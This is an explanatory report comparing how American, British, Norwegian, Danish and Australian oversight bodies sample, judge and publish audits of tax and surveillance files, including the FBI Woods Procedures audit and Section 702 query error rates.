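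In 2008, TIGTA found that the IRS might have violated taxpayers' rights in 3 of 82 cases, or 3.7 per cent. Four reviews later it found 2 in 60, or 3.3 per cent. By 2015 the rate had risen to 12.3 per cent. Accounting Today's *IRS Improperly Withheld Information in FOIA Requests* reports that the IRS had wrongly withheld information in 8 of 65 cases, from a pool of 2,809. A law-firm blog, Tax Controversy 360's *TIGTA Report*, gives 14.3 per cent for a later review, and Cameron (2022), in *TIGTA Finds IRS Didn't Follow FOIA Rules In 16% Of Denials*, reports 16 per cent.

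Each of these samples is small, and eight errors in 65 cases is compatible with a true rate from about 6 to 23 per cent. But TIGTA drew them at random, so anyone can combine them. The two early samples together contain 5 errors in 142 cases, and if the true rate had stayed the same, chance would produce a rise as large as the one to 8 in 65 only about one time in 50. The 2022 figure needs more care because it seems to count any failure to follow the disclosure rules, not only wrongful withholding.

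TIGTA uses the same design for liens, the government's legal claims on the property of people who owe tax. When the IRS first files a public notice of a lien for a tax period, it must write to the taxpayer within five business days and explain the right to a hearing. For TIGTA's *Fiscal Year 2025 Statutory Review of Compliance* (2025), the IRS supplied data on 182,156 notices filed in the year to June 2024. TIGTA checked the data against the IRS's systems and removed the notices that did not require such a letter, leaving 109,531. It based the sample size on 90 per cent confidence, an expected error rate of 2 per cent and a margin of error of 2.5 percentage points. It read 116 files, and an outside statistician helped to review the sampling plan and the projections.

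In 5 of the 116 cases, the IRS had failed to send a copy of the letter to every representative, such as an accountant, whom the taxpayer had chosen to receive one. From this, TIGTA estimated that the same failure occurred in 4,721 cases across the whole pool, with 90 per cent confidence that the true number lay between 1,878 and 9,689. The top of that range is about five times the bottom, but it is still a sound estimate for a pool that included more than 109,000 files TIGTA did not read.

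TIGTA found no late IRS letters in its random sample of 116. By the rule of three, up to 2.6 per cent of the letters in the pool, about 2,800, could still have gone out late. The year before, TIGTA had reported 272 late letters. If the 2025 pool had also contained 272, a sample of that size would have missed all of them about three times in four.

For that reason TIGTA has sometimes added targeted files to its random ones. One year, it found that the IRS had correctly addressed and mailed every letter in a random sample of 116. It also picked 120 undelivered letters, and in five of those the address did not match the one on the IRS's computer. In 2022, TIGTA paired a random sample of 117 with 34 undelivered letters. Because it reported the two groups separately, the targeted files did not distort the error rate.

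The lien reviews also show the limits of small random samples for comparing years. Among sampled cases where the taxpayer had a representative, the IRS failed to notify the representative in 9 per cent for the 2021 report, 11 per cent for 2022, 17 per cent for 2023, 7 per cent for 2024 and 9 per cent for 2025. The fall from 17 to 7 per cent was a change from 7 cases in 42 to 3 in 41, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about three times in ten.

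### When the pool is too small to sample

TIGTA must also check every year whether the IRS follows the law when it seizes property for unpaid tax, and it has chosen which seizures to review in three ways. For the year to June 2007, it drew 50 of 683 at random and found a breach of the tax code in 19 of them. For the year to June 2018, it used its judgement to select 52 of 260. Its *Fiscal Year 2025 Mandatory Review of Compliance With Legal Guidelines* (2025) covered all 105 seizures.

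A full review makes sense at that size. If two of 105 seizures were unlawful, TIGTA would need to read 82 files for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, so sampling would save little work. Reading every file also removes sampling error, so TIGTA could state as fact that the IRS had misapplied money in the accounts of eight taxpayers, and that it had seized the property of five others and then released it because of legal or procedural mistakes. But nobody can compare the 2018 findings with those of 2007 or 2025, because TIGTA chose the 2018 files by judgement and they may have been better or worse than the rest.

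A review of every case still depends on a complete list. TIGTA compared two versions of the IRS's seizure log, dated eight weeks apart, and found that four seizures were missing. Three of them, of property worth more than $1.1 million, were also missing from the IRS's published statistics for 2023.

### Britain: a random sample with priority factors

In Britain, IPCO's inspectors take a random sample and add files chosen by "priority factors", according to IPCO's *Selecting material for inspection*. These factors include the likelihood that officers obtained sensitive material, earlier concerns about that authority or similar ones, errors the authority has reported, and points raised by a judicial commissioner. Inspectors may read everything at small bodies that seldom use their powers. They also do so for especially sensitive matters such as the use of children as informants. Police forces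 and other law enforcement agencies authorised four child informants in 2024, and IPCO inspected each case.

IPCO states that it does not aim for "a fixed statistically representative sample". Its published material on the random part of the selection does not specify how many files inspectors should draw or each file's chance of selection, so readers cannot use the findings to estimate how common a problem is across all files.

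The Interception of Communications Commissioner, IPCO's predecessor for phone data, was more willing to say how much it sampled. In the report for 2012, the Commissioner estimated that inspectors read about 10 per cent of the requests of large users, such as police forces and intelligence agencies. The authorities counted the orders they issued but not the applications behind them, so the Commissioner had to guess that there was one application for every three orders. A survey by the office produced about the same figure for 2013. The Commissioner was satisfied that a random sample of this size gave "a reliable picture".

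The percentage of files sampled is a poor measure of an audit's reliability. A 10 per cent sample of 20,000 files contains 2,000, which would expose almost any common fault. But if five files out of 100 are in breach, a 10 per cent sample has only a 42 per cent chance of including at least one of them. The office avoided this problem for the small users because its inspectors could generally read all their files.

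The inspectors also kept reading until they were satisfied that they had an accurate picture of the authority. That is sensible for an investigator, but it makes the resulting error rate unreliable. An inspector who expects good work will stop after a run of files without errors, while one who suspects trouble will continue until they find it, so the two can arrive at different error rates from the same pool of files.

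The old office's method was otherwise strong. The Interception of Communications Commissioner wrote in the report for 2013 that inspectors drew files both from the authority's records and from data supplied by the phone companies. When they found an error of a kind that might recur, the authority had to find every other case of it. They also searched an authority's whole system, for instance to review every decision by one approving officer and see whether that officer was approving requests without proper scrutiny. By 2016, the Commissioner could take random samples and run such searches directly on the system that MI5, the domestic security service, used for phone data it had collected in bulk.

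Searches like these check one feature of every file, so they need no sampling. IPCO can now do something similar with phone-data requests, because its own staff decide most of them, about 25,000 a month. IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) could therefore report that the share of requests in its main system that authorities marked urgent fell from 25 per cent in April to 18 per cent in November, after IPCO complained of misuse. A person still has to read the file to decide whether a request was really urgent.

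### Australia and Denmark: selection by risk

When Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman inspects agencies that use the powers heavily, it targets high-risk files, which it says gives "more efficient and meaningful assurance". That is true if assurance means finding and fixing faults. But the heaviest users also have the most files, so they are the agencies for which outsiders most need an estimate of what is in the files inspectors did not read.

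TET, the Danish oversight board, chooses a method separately for each audit. It may check every file, take random or targeted samples, screen content by computer, inspect premises, or rely on interviews and written questions. It decides only after studying the system and the law that applies to it, and it considers the risk and what earlier audits found. Unlike the American law on refusals, a government bill introduced in Folketinget, the Danish parliament, during the 2023–24 session required TET to take a risk-based approach in its checks on PET, the domestic service.

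TET's early audits of searches in FE's raw data produced error rates that outsiders could discuss. FE's analysts normally need a court order before they may search this data for people in Denmark. EDRi, a European network of digital-rights groups, described the 2016 findings in its article *Oversight Board report* (2017). In a sample of searches, 12 per cent were unlawful because the analyst should have known beforehand that the results would mostly concern people in Denmark. Of the court-authorised cases TET examined, 11 per cent went outside the time limits in the order. FE's head said all the unlawful searches were mistakes, since they followed no systematic pattern. The defence minister confirmed to Folketinget that the sample checks had found unlawful searches, and said FE had already taken steps to keep them to a minimum.

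A rate of 12 per cent in a sample is alarming, but its meaning depends on how TET drew the sample and how many searches there were in total. EDRi's account gives neither, and EDRi points out that TET did not publish the total. If TET picked searches that looked likely to involve Danish phone numbers, the overall rate was probably much lower. If the sample was random, 12 per cent means 120 unlawful searches in a year with 1,000 searches, and 12,000 in a year with 100,000.

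In 2025 TET checked two of FE's systems for searching raw data and had no remarks. TET did not report how many searches it read, so this result does not show that the rate fell from 12 per cent to nearly zero, though FE may well have improved that much. If TET read 30 searches at random and found nothing wrong, the true rate could still be almost 10 per cent. If it read 300, the limit would be 1 per cent. TET could settle this by publishing its sample size, which seems unlikely to help a foreign spy.

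### Insight against comparable rates

IPCO has a serious case for its approach. In its report for 2018, it argued that each inspection should give insight into how an authority works, and that "one size of inspection does not fit all". Some inspections concentrate on staff training or on how an authority protects its material, and a set quota of files would take time away from that. IPCO oversees about 600 authorities, many of which hardly use their powers, and it expected about 4 per cent less funding in 2025–26 than the year before. Its predecessor also thought that inspecting and understanding systems mattered more in the end than reading more applications. The unauthorised approvals in Canberra support that view, because one fault there led police to thousands of requests.

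The drawback is that nobody can measure whether authorities are getting better or worse. In its report on 2024, IPCO covers 84 inspections of local authorities and 59 of other public bodies in a single paragraph, citing "good levels of compliance" and no concern worth reporting. If inspectors had read ten random files on each visit, that would be 1,430 clean files and strong evidence of a low breach rate, but two or three per visit would be much weaker evidence. The paragraph doesn't include the number of files read, so a reader has to trust the inspectors' judgement, which may be excellent but is also what an outsider would want to check.

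Regulators of accounting firms face the same difficulty. IFIAR, their international forum, warns in its yearly survey that its members choose what to inspect based on risk, and that a change from one year to the next does not necessarily mean a lasting change in quality.

IPCO is right about single inspections, but random samples could still produce a useful breach rate for the country as a whole. Ten random files cannot give a useful rate for one police force, and an inspector who spent the whole visit on random files would learn less than one who followed up last year's problem. But IPCO's inspectors already take a random sample. If they had drawn ten files in each of their 393 inspections in 2024, and recorded each file's chance of selection, they would have had 3,930 files. With a true breach rate of 5 per cent, the national estimate would have a margin of error well under one percentage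 point. The margin would be wider in practice, because a file from a small council would have to count for less than one from the Metropolitan Police. Even so, IPCO could compare one year with the next by adding a short count to each inspection report.

This works only if inspectors record the random and priority files separately, as TIGTA does, and judge them by the same standard every year. It may also make authorities argue harder over each finding, since every error would change a published figure. That is a drawback for an office that depends on authorities to report their own mistakes.

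### Who draws the numbers

The oversight body must draw the random numbers itself, because an institution that controls the draw can cheat without leaving any trace. Suppose 5 per cent of an agency's files are in breach, the agency knows which ones, and the auditor asks it to pick 59 at random. About one random sample in 20 will contain no breaches. A dishonest agency can keep drawing samples until it gets one with no breaches, which takes about 20 attempts on average and only seconds on a computer. That sample would still come from a genuine random draw, so no test of the 59 files could reveal that the agency had discarded others.

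The agency should also learn as late as possible which files the auditor has chosen, for the same reasons that advance notice of an inspection is risky. Choosing files in a fixed pattern, such as every twentieth file, is almost as risky if the agency can guess the starting point, because it can then put an awkward case where it won't be picked.

Most of the bodies above follow the basic rule. IPCO emphasises that its inspectors, not the authority, choose the material. TIGTA drew its own sample from the IRS's data, and TET picks cases directly in the services' systems. *Features of oversight bodies*, a European comparison, concludes more generally that overseers' access should not depend on what the services consider relevant.

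A careful procedure also protects the auditor from suspicion. The agency first hands over a numbered list, and the auditor stores a copy or records a digital fingerprint of it, a short code that would change if anyone altered an entry. Someone generates the random starting number only after this step, ideally by a means that neither side controls, such as dice thrown with both present. The auditor feeds the number into a published program that selects the files. A later reviewer with the same list and number will get the same files, and can confirm that the auditor neither singled out an unpopular unit nor avoided a case that a minister preferred to keep closed.

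If the agency cannot find one of the chosen files, the auditor should not accept a substitute, because the agency could then remove any file from the sample by losing it. The safest course is to report the missing file and count it as a possible breach, so that the upper estimate of the error rate includes it.

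## How a file is judged and who reviews the findings

In the invented police audit, inspectors found material errors in six of 100 random files and estimated 120 such files for the whole year. A stricter inspector might have counted nine, which would have raised the estimate to 180. The result therefore depends on what the inspectors count as an error and on who can change their count before it is published.

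### What a reader checks

A reader first checks who approved the use of the power and whether that person had the authority. *cops failed to act above the line with data phone taps*, by the Australian news agency AAP, describes a case from an Ombudsman's report in which the usual authorising officer was on leave and the stand-in had not considered a warrant. The head of the Norwegian Intelligence Service may approve the collection of cross-border communications in urgent cases. When a deputy once did so instead, the EOS Committee asked the service to consider clarifying the deputy's powers.

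The reader then compares what the approval allowed with what the agency did. PST, Norway's domestic security service, began audio surveillance of several people under an urgent decision that covered only records of past communications. In another case, it collected such records about a person the decision did not cover, and took more than two months to correct the mistake after noticing it. PST itself reported both cases to the committee.

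Dates are the easiest thing to check, because a computer can compare them in every file. If no new information about a registered person comes in for five years, PST must reconsider whether it still needs what it has registered. In May 2025 a short program listed more than 6,500 registrations that were overdue for this review. PST cut the backlog to 2,000 by August and reported in December that it had cleared the rest.

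It takes longer to check whether the facts in an application were true and complete. For hidden cameras, the EOS Committee asks for images that show the camera angle, which it can compare with the court's decision. In one case the picture included a social meeting place that PST had not mentioned to the court. PST explained to the committee why it needed to film there, but the committee criticised PST because the court had not had the chance to consider the question.

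Finally, the reader checks whether the agency deleted what it had no right to keep. The EOS Committee found that PST had failed to delete records linked to hundreds of conversations between lawyers and their clients. In Australia, the Commonwealth Ombudsman criticised the federal police for keeping information from surveillance devices.

Even a deletion rule can be hard to apply to a file. Denmark's FE must delete information about a Danish resident after 15 years. For each item, the reader has to decide whether FE collected it as part of its intelligence work, whether the person lives in Denmark now, and whether FE has since received anything new about the same matter. Tilsynet med Efterretningstjenesterne (TET) considers the rule extremely difficult to follow. FE's systems often do not record the purpose of collection, people move in and out of the country, and FE's analysts rarely organise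 their work into separate cases.

### Legality review and second-guessing

A legality review like the Commonwealth Ombudsman's does not reconsider the decision to issue a warrant, but it can still examine everything the judge relied on. The EOS Committee took this approach to the hidden camera. It said the court could not properly weigh a fact it did not have, without claiming that the court should have refused permission.

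This restraint makes sense because the law gives the decision to the judge, and an auditor who reopened it would be acting as a second judge without a judge's responsibility. An auditor also knows how the operation ended. If officers bugged a suspect for six months and heard nothing of interest, the warrant looks like a mistake, even though it may have been sensible at the time.

But many surveillance laws also allow an officer to use a power only when it is necessary and proportionate, so a legality review has to involve some questions of judgement. An auditor can check from the file that the officer weighed the intrusion, or can ask whether the officer weighed it correctly, which comes close to making the decision again. The EOS Committee may not review how effective the services are or how they set priorities, but it may say that a decision was clearly unreasonable, and the law requires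 it to make sure that the services use no more intrusive means than they need.

In 2025 the committee reviewed a case in which PST had given a foreign service information about a Norwegian citizen, on condition that it was used only for intelligence purposes. There were signs that the service had broken the condition. The committee, which had criticised cooperation with the same service before, expressed reasonable doubt about whether PST had examined proportionality thoroughly enough. It criticised how PST had reached its decision and did not simply replace that decision with its own.

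### The Woods Procedures

The best-documented example of judging files one fact at a time is an audit of the FBI by the inspector general of the US Justice Department (DOJ). Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA), the FBI can secretly search the property or intercept the communications of suspected spies and terrorists if a special court finds probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Only the government appears before the court, and a target rarely gets to challenge the order later, so the judge depends on the FBI to get the facts right.

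In November 2000 the court complained about errors in 75 applications. The FBI responded in April 2001 with the Woods Procedures, which are meant to make every application "scrupulously accurate". The agent on the case must compile a Woods File with a document supporting each factual statement in the application. If the application describes an informant as reliable, the agent must confirm this with the informant's handler. A supervisor then reviews the file, and the agent and supervisor both sign a form stating that the documents support every statement. An order against an American lasts up to 90 days, and each time the FBI asks to renew it, the agent is supposed to recheck the old facts.

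In December 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general reported serious errors or omissions in all four applications the FBI had made to watch Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign. The inspector general then began a wider audit to find out whether these applications were unusual, and published the results in *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021).

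The FBI had made 3,399 FISA applications concerning Americans and other US persons in the five years to September 2019. The auditors visited eight field offices of different sizes, which had submitted more than 700 of these applications, and used their own judgement to select 29, keeping the mix of terrorism and counterintelligence cases close to the overall mix. They said the results could not be generalised to the other applications. They had considered a larger sample, but the pandemic made it too difficult to travel and work with classified papers.

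The audit describes advance notice only for the Justice Department's own reviews, not for the inspector general's visits. Department lawyers used to tell a field office which applications they would check, and FBI policy advised supervisors to go through the Woods File again beforehand. Lawyers in the FBI's field offices did separate checks and could choose the files themselves. The inspector general read 34 reports from both kinds of review and counted about 390 problems in them. Since offices could prepare or choose these files, the files that nobody reviewed were probably no better. The Department has since stopped giving notice, and FBI headquarters now selects the files that the field lawyers check.

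### What the auditors found

At each office, the auditors tried to trace every factual statement in an application to a document in the Woods File. They noted statements that the documents contradicted, did not clearly support, or did not mention. They did not search the rest of the case papers for support or look for facts the agent had left out.

The FBI could not find the original Woods File for four of the 29 applications, and in three of those cases it did not know whether one had ever existed. The other 25 all had apparent errors or poorly supported facts, averaging about 20 per application, with about 65 in the worst. In March 2020 the inspector general published these early findings as a warning, and within days the court ordered the government to assess how serious the errors were.

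FBI lawyers then reread all 29 applications, this time using the full case papers, and the Justice Department reported 209 errors in 27 of them to the court. The inspector general's concerns led to 162 of these, and the FBI's lawyers found the rest. The auditors counted another 209 lapses where the Woods File lacked a proper document but the FBI later found one elsewhere, for a total of 418 failures to follow the procedure.

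The Department judged four of the 209 errors to be material. One application reported that the target had expressed support for an organisation, but left out evidence that he or she had done so to provoke the police. Another described support for a group when the evidence showed support for a cause. A third gave a date on which the target was using a bank or other financial account, although some of the evidence for this was several years older. The fourth error was a missing statement about an informant's reliability. The Department classed the other 205 errors as non-material:

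| Type of error | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Statement differs from its source | 93 | The application had the target returning from a country of counterintelligence concern, but the document named a country on another continent |
| Wrong date | 42 | The application dated a review of records to November 2015, but it took place in July |
| Typing error | 38 | A quotation read "will be ready" instead of "I'll be ready" |
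| No supporting document anywhere | 17 | The application traced information to the target's relative, but the document showed only that an informant had supplied it |
| Wrong source | 15 | The application credited social media for information that came from an informant |

The FBI also searched for every Woods File from January 2015 to March 2020. The inspector general found at least 183 missing or incomplete files among more than 7,000 applications, about 2.6 per cent. In the audit, four out of 29 were missing or incomplete, or 14 per cent. At a rate of 2.6 per cent, a random sample of 29 would include four or more such files less than one time in 100. The auditors may have picked unusually bad offices, or the true total may be far above 183, which they described as a minimum.

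### Do the errors matter?

In July 2020 the FBI announced that the Department had found only two material errors, and that neither had affected the court's finding of probable cause. Describing the other 201 errors, it mentioned misspelled words and slightly wrong dates. The inspector general objected that 124 of the 201 were neither typing errors nor wrong dates. Three months later the Department reported two more material errors to the court.

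The error rate also depends on whether an auditor counts statements or applications. The first 14 applications that the Department assessed contained about 2,651 factual statements, of which 64, or 2.4 per cent, had errors. But 27 of the 29 applications, or 93 per cent, contained at least one error. The statement rate alone could suggest careful work, but a judge approves whole applications, so an auditor should publish both rates.

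*Top Experts Analyze Inspector General’s Report Finding Problems in FBI Surveillance Process* (Reiss Center on Law and Security, 2020) collects arguments that the FBI's critics and defenders made soon after the early findings. Andrew McCabe, a former deputy director of the FBI, pointed out that the auditors had compared each application only with its Woods File. The missing documents might be elsewhere in the case papers, in which case an agent had broken a filing rule but had not misled a judge. The later figures partly support him, since the FBI found documents elsewhere for half of the 418 lapses. The other half were errors in what the court had read.

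Julian Sanchez of the libertarian Cato Institute argued that a review process that let through so many errors would let through serious ones too. Mary McCord, who once led the Justice Department's National Security Division, compared the findings to prosecutors' concealment of evidence at the 2008 trial of Senator Ted Stevens. After that trial, the Department told prosecutors to take a broad view of what was material and to disclose more. McCord wanted a similar change for FISA.

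Sanchez also argued that error counts can mislead. The first Page application had eight Woods failures and the last had 16, both below the average of about 20 in the 29 files, yet the Department later accepted that at least two of the four Page applications had not established probable cause. The worst faults were omissions, such as failing to tell the court about interviews that contradicted an important source. The Woods Procedures cannot detect these, because a file can contain a document for every statement in an application even when the application leaves out a fact that would have changed the judge's mind.

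The Department began reviewing applications for completeness in May 2020. In the six months to February 2021, its lawyers checked 42 applications for missing facts and 30 for accuracy. Completeness reviews take more time because the reader has to know the whole investigation, not just the statements in the application.

The inspector general's best argument, which is about trust rather than outcomes, is that the court takes the government's word for the facts. If judges expect mistakes, they have to check the facts themselves or approve surveillance on uncertain grounds. The auditors also met field staff who dismissed the problem, and one office complained that the effort was going into "picture perfect Woods binders". That office had a point, because documenting the spelling of a street name takes time away from looking for contrary evidence, but an agent does not always know in advance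 which facts will matter.

### Who should decide what is material

Under the Department's rules, a fact is material if it is relevant to the outcome of the probable cause decision, and an error is material if it could influence that decision. The inspector general chose not to judge whether the errors were material. This limited the audit to questions that could be settled from documents, but it left the Department to decide how serious the errors were.

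Lawyers in the National Security Division's Office of Intelligence made the decision. They also draft FISA applications and present them to the court, so they were in effect judging their own work. However, they know the law and the cases, and the court's rules oblige them to correct mistakes. In 30 instances they overruled FBI field staff, who had told the auditors that something was not an error, and reported the error to the court. One of these was a material omission that the field office had called "subjective" and not material.

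Before the audit, however, the FBI had made much of this decision itself. Its field lawyers had to report only the errors they considered potentially material. None of the roughly 390 problems in the earlier reviews counted as material, and the Office of Intelligence told the auditors that the FBI had not asked for its opinion. The absence of material errors is hard to interpret because the FBI both made the errors and decided which ones the next reviewer saw.

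The court is in the best position to decide whether an error is material, because the question is what would have influenced its own decision. It may have had an effect even without taking over the classification, since the Department's letter reporting two more material errors also answered the court's questions about the Department's earlier filings. But a judge who approved an application may be reluctant to conclude that it should have failed. A different judge could read the corrected application without knowing what happened to the original. Liza Goitein of the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute, suggested to the Reiss Center on Law and Security that the court could appoint outside lawyers to check the files, though she acknowledged that this would slow the process considerably.

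Courts do not have time to judge whether every error in every audit is material. The auditor could publish all the errors by type, the agency could argue which are material, and the court could rule on a random sample of those the agency considers harmless. The share on which the judges disagreed with the agency would show the public roughly how far to trust its classification. For the 29 applications, the public has only short descriptions of the errors. Putting a suspect on the wrong continent seems like an error that could influence a judge, but other facts in the secret application may have made the suspect's trip unimportant.

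### Two readers for the same file

The agent and the supervisor were both supposed to read each Woods File. The auditors usually found no sign of the supervisor's review except a signature. Even a diligent supervisor might accept a statement without looking for the supporting document, because they already knew the case. The inspector general therefore recommended that the FBI consider a check by someone independent of the investigation.

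An oversight body can test its own readers in the same way, by giving the same files to two inspectors who do not see each other's answers. Suppose Anna and Ben each read the same 100 files and decide whether each contains a material error:

| | Ben finds an error | Ben finds none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anna finds an error** | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| **Anna finds none** | 6 | 84 | 90 |
| **Total** | 12 | 88 | 100 |

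Anna and Ben report similar error rates, 10 and 12 per cent, and agree on 90 of the 100 files. But most files are sound, so two readers would agree on most of them even if they guessed. If Anna marked 10 per cent of the files at random and Ben 12 per cent, they would both mark about 1.2 files and both pass about 79.2, an agreement of 80.4. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, removes this effect by dividing the actual improvement over chance by the largest possible improvement:

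(90 − 80.4) / (100 − 80.4) = 0.49

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so Anna and Ben are about halfway between the two. They agree on only six of the 16 files in which either found an error. The overall error rate may be about right, but an officer whose file Anna criticised would have good reason to ask for a second opinion.

The next step is to find out why they disagree. If Anna noticed an expired warrant that Ben overlooked, the file contains an error. Suppose all 16 files turn out to contain errors of this kind. Anna caught six of Ben's 12, which suggests that she notices about half of all errors. Her ten would then be half of a total of about 20, so both readers would have missed about four files with errors. The true number is probably higher, because an error that is hard for Anna to see is likely to be hard for Ben too.

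If reviewers disagree about whether an officer's reasons were good enough, more careful reading will not help. The office needs to decide what counts as a good reason, write it down and apply it to every file. Otherwise a change of reviewers could look like a change in the agency's behaviour.

A second reading of every file doubles the work, but a second reader could take a random 20 of the 100. These should include files that the first reader passed, because someone who sees only the criticised files can correct false alarms but can't find errors the first reader missed.

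The FBI audit shows roughly how much readers can differ. Field staff rejected 30 findings that the Department's lawyers upheld, nearly a fifth of the 162 errors that began as concerns raised by the inspector general. The field staff were defending their own work, so two neutral inspectors would probably agree more often. At TET, a manager approves each audit and the board discusses the result. This should catch weak reasoning, but both already know the first reader's conclusion.

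### The agency's reply

Before an oversight body publishes a criticism, the agency normally gets a chance to answer it. In Australia this happens at the exit meeting and again when the agency comments on the draft. In Norway, the law requires the EOS Committee to hear the head of the service first. A reply can correct an auditor's mistake. The FBI's auditors dropped some concerns after talking to the agents, and documents found outside the Woods Files changed the meaning of half the lapses.

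TET formally consulted FE 14 times in 2025 and received three answers by the deadline. The late answers were eight days overdue on average. That delay is minor, but an agency could hold up a critical report by deliberately replying late.

The agency may also want its response made public. The EOS Committee studied PST's requests to Oslo District Court for secret surveillance and reported that 91 per cent were for preventive work. PST needs weaker grounds for suspicion in these cases than in a criminal investigation, and in 2005 parliament had expected it to use the preventive power only as a safety valve. PST asked the committee to publish its response, a letter dated 13 February 2026, which is appended to the committee's report for 2025.

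In the letter, PST head Beate Gangås argued that the service has to detect threats long before it has enough evidence for an investigation. Foreign services also often share information on condition that nobody uses it as evidence, which makes it harder to open a criminal case. She added that the committee had reported the trend for years without criticising it. Her explanation for the 91 per cent is plausible, and the letter shows that parliament had known about the change for some time. It does not show that each request was justified, and the public cannot check because the rulings are secret.

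The American inspector general goes further by testing the replies. The FBI and the National Security Division both accepted all ten recommendations, although the FBI denied that its public statements had shown a tolerance for error. The inspector general printed their letters in full, assessed them one by one, and closed five of the recommendations. In one reply, the FBI wrote that it had strengthened the supervisor's review of Woods Files. The auditors read the new policy and found that it relied on a form that had required much the same signature since at least 2011, so they left that recommendation open.

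### Grades and refusals

The Commonwealth Ombudsman distinguishes between suggestions and recommendations. According to iTnews' *Ombudsman sees serious issues spike for surveillance law usage*, a recommendation means that a problem is serious or that an agency has made too little progress on an earlier one. In 2019–20 the Ombudsman made 29 recommendations to six agencies, compared with 21 recommendations to three agencies the year before. The rise does not necessarily mean that agencies made more new mistakes, because an old problem can lead to a recommendation if it remains unsolved.

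In *Ombudsman makes 22 recommendations on use of covert electronic surveillance* (2025), Commonwealth Ombudsman Iain Anderson expressed deep concern that some findings had recurred over many years. Northern Territory police had received the same finding about missing procedures and training for five years, according to AAP. The Ombudsman can only make recommendations, so it is up to the agency or the minister to act on them.

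TET grades its findings with seven standard phrases and publishes what each one means. The mildest says that an audit gives no cause for remarks, and the next that TET cannot make an assessment. TET calls something "remarkable" if it would surprise an outsider, and "problematic" if it has found no breach but sees a high risk of one. It says it "can establish" an isolated breach of the law, calls a significant breach "criticisable", and calls a serious one "extremely criticisable". In 2025, 12 of its 16 audits of FE gave no cause for remarks, and none was graded "extremely criticisable". The scale makes it harder for TET to soften a finding without readers noticing, though TET still decides which breaches are significant.

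If FE refuses to follow a TET recommendation, it must tell TET and refer the matter to the defence minister without unnecessary delay. Since 2014, TET or FE has put seven questions about how to interpret the rules to the minister. The minister decided three of them, taking between four months and a year for each. In March 2025 the ministry sent back the other four, including the dispute over FE's data security. TET then decided not to pursue one of the four.

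One interpretation can change the results of many later audits, because it determines which files count as breaches. A court would be more independent than the minister responsible for FE, but it can rule only if someone brings a case.

### Limits on publication

The public may see only part of a complete finding. In Norway, the services receive the passages about themselves before the annual report is published, so that they can identify classified information and point out factual errors. If the EOS Committee disagrees with a service about what is classified, the decision of the service or its ministry is binding. The committee can still tell parliament that there is classified information its members ought to see, so the service at least cannot hide the existence of a problem from them.

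People who complain about surveillance learn even less. The committee may tell them only whether there were grounds for criticism, because even the fact that a person was not under surveillance is secret. If it thinks someone deserves a fuller explanation, it has to ask the service or the ministry. It did so in one complaint against PST in 2025, and PST refused.

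## The FBI's database searches: from sampling to checking every query

Until 2024, the US Justice Department checked only a sample of the FBI's searches of one large store of intercepted messages. A law passed that April required it to check every search that the FBI had labelled as concerning an American. Auditors seldom move from sampling to full review of the same power, and here officials have published figures from both periods.

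### Section 702 and the query standard

Congress added Section 702 to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 2008. Under the older parts of the act, the FBI needs a court order for each person it watches. Under Section 702, the surveillance court approves general rules once a year. The agencies then choose foreign targets abroad themselves and require American communications companies to hand over the targets' messages. According to KIOS's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026), the agencies collect the communications of hundreds of thousands of foreigners a year. They may not target Americans, which here includes many companies. But if a foreign target emails someone in Chicago, the agencies get that person's replies too.

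A query is a search of this material for a name, phone number, email address or other term. It collects nothing new, but it can bring up an American's private messages without a warrant. The FBI can search only the material from targets relevant to its own full national security investigations. Those targets made up about 3 per cent of the total in 2025, according to the *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), written by the staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog.

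The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025) sets out the three parts of the query standard:

- **Purpose:** the person searching must be looking for foreign intelligence.
- **Justification:** they must have specific facts that make it reasonably likely the search will find some.
- **Design:** they must tailor the search so that it does not bring up other material unnecessarily.

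An agent who knows that a suspected foreign spy keeps phoning a number in Ohio has the specific facts that the standard requires to search for that number. FBI staff who searched for people arrested during the protests of summer 2020 had no such facts about them. If the agent mistypes the Ohio number, that search also fails the standard, because nobody has specific facts about the mistyped number.

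### Who checks the queries

Lawyers in the Justice Department's National Security Division do most of the checking. They belong to the same office that ruled on the errors in the Woods Procedures audit, and they must report every breach to the surveillance court. They cannot search the FBI's systems themselves, so they work from logs that the FBI sends them and ask staff about unclear cases.

The FBI has had an Office of Internal Auditing since 2020, when the attorney general ordered its creation after a series of bad findings. The Justice Department's inspector general reviews the system occasionally, usually at Congress's request. For the 2025 review, the inspector general's staff interviewed 26 people and read internal documents, but relied on the National Security Division to identify which queries broke the rules.

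Each year the surveillance court reviews the rules and how the agencies have applied them. In 2018 it found that the FBI's practice violated the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches. The court can also ask for files, and in April 2025, when it approved new rules for collection about drug trafficking, it ordered the government to supply random samples of the queries with their justifications and results. Otherwise it depends largely on what the Department reports, so almost every published error rate rests on the judgement of government lawyers or the FBI's own auditors.

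### Error rates from 2018 to 2025

The Justice Department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) assess the programme every six months. ODNI's *Release of the 22nd Joint Assessment of Section 702 Compliance* (2022) reports that the FBI's query error rate fell from 23.94 per cent in one period to 13.71 per cent in the next. The table shows these figures alongside later ones.

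| Queries made | Who checked, and what | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| June–November 2018 | Justice Department and ODNI: queries from selected field offices | 23.94% |
| December 2018–May 2019 | Same | 13.71% |
| April 2020–March 2021 | FBI audit office: sample of 2,159 | 18% |
| July 2021–March 2022 | FBI audit office: sample of 558 | 4% |
| December 2023–May 2024 | Justice Department and ODNI: queries from selected field offices | 5.29% |
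| April 2024–April 2025 | National Security Division: all 9,089 queries labelled as concerning Americans | 1.4% |

The compliance rate was 82 and then 96 per cent in the FBI's own two audits, and 98.6 per cent in the full review after the 2024 law. The rows of the table measure different things, so this rise is not clear evidence of steady progress. The joint assessments cover queries about both foreigners and Americans. The FBI's audits also included searches of material from traditional surveillance, for which a judge had approved each target. The last row covers only queries about Americans, which an FBI lawyer now normally has to approve beforehand.

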